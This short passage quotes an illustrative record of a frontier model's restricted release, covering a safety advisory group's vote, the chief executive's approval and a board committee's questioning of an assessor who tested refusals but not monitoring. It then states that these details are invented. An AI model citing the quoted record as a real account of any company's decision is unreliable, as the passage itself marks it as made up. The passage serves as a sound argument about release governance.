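> The Safety Advisory Group recommended a restricted release on 28 August, with one member dissenting. The chief executive accepted the recommendation on 30 August. The board's committee had received the full capability and safeguard reports on 27 August, and it questioned the outside assessor without management present. The assessor had tested the refusals but not the monitoring. The committee did not ask for a delay.

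These details are invented, because OpenAI has published no record like this for Astra. A committee that had to approve such a record would find it harder to overlook the untested monitoring.
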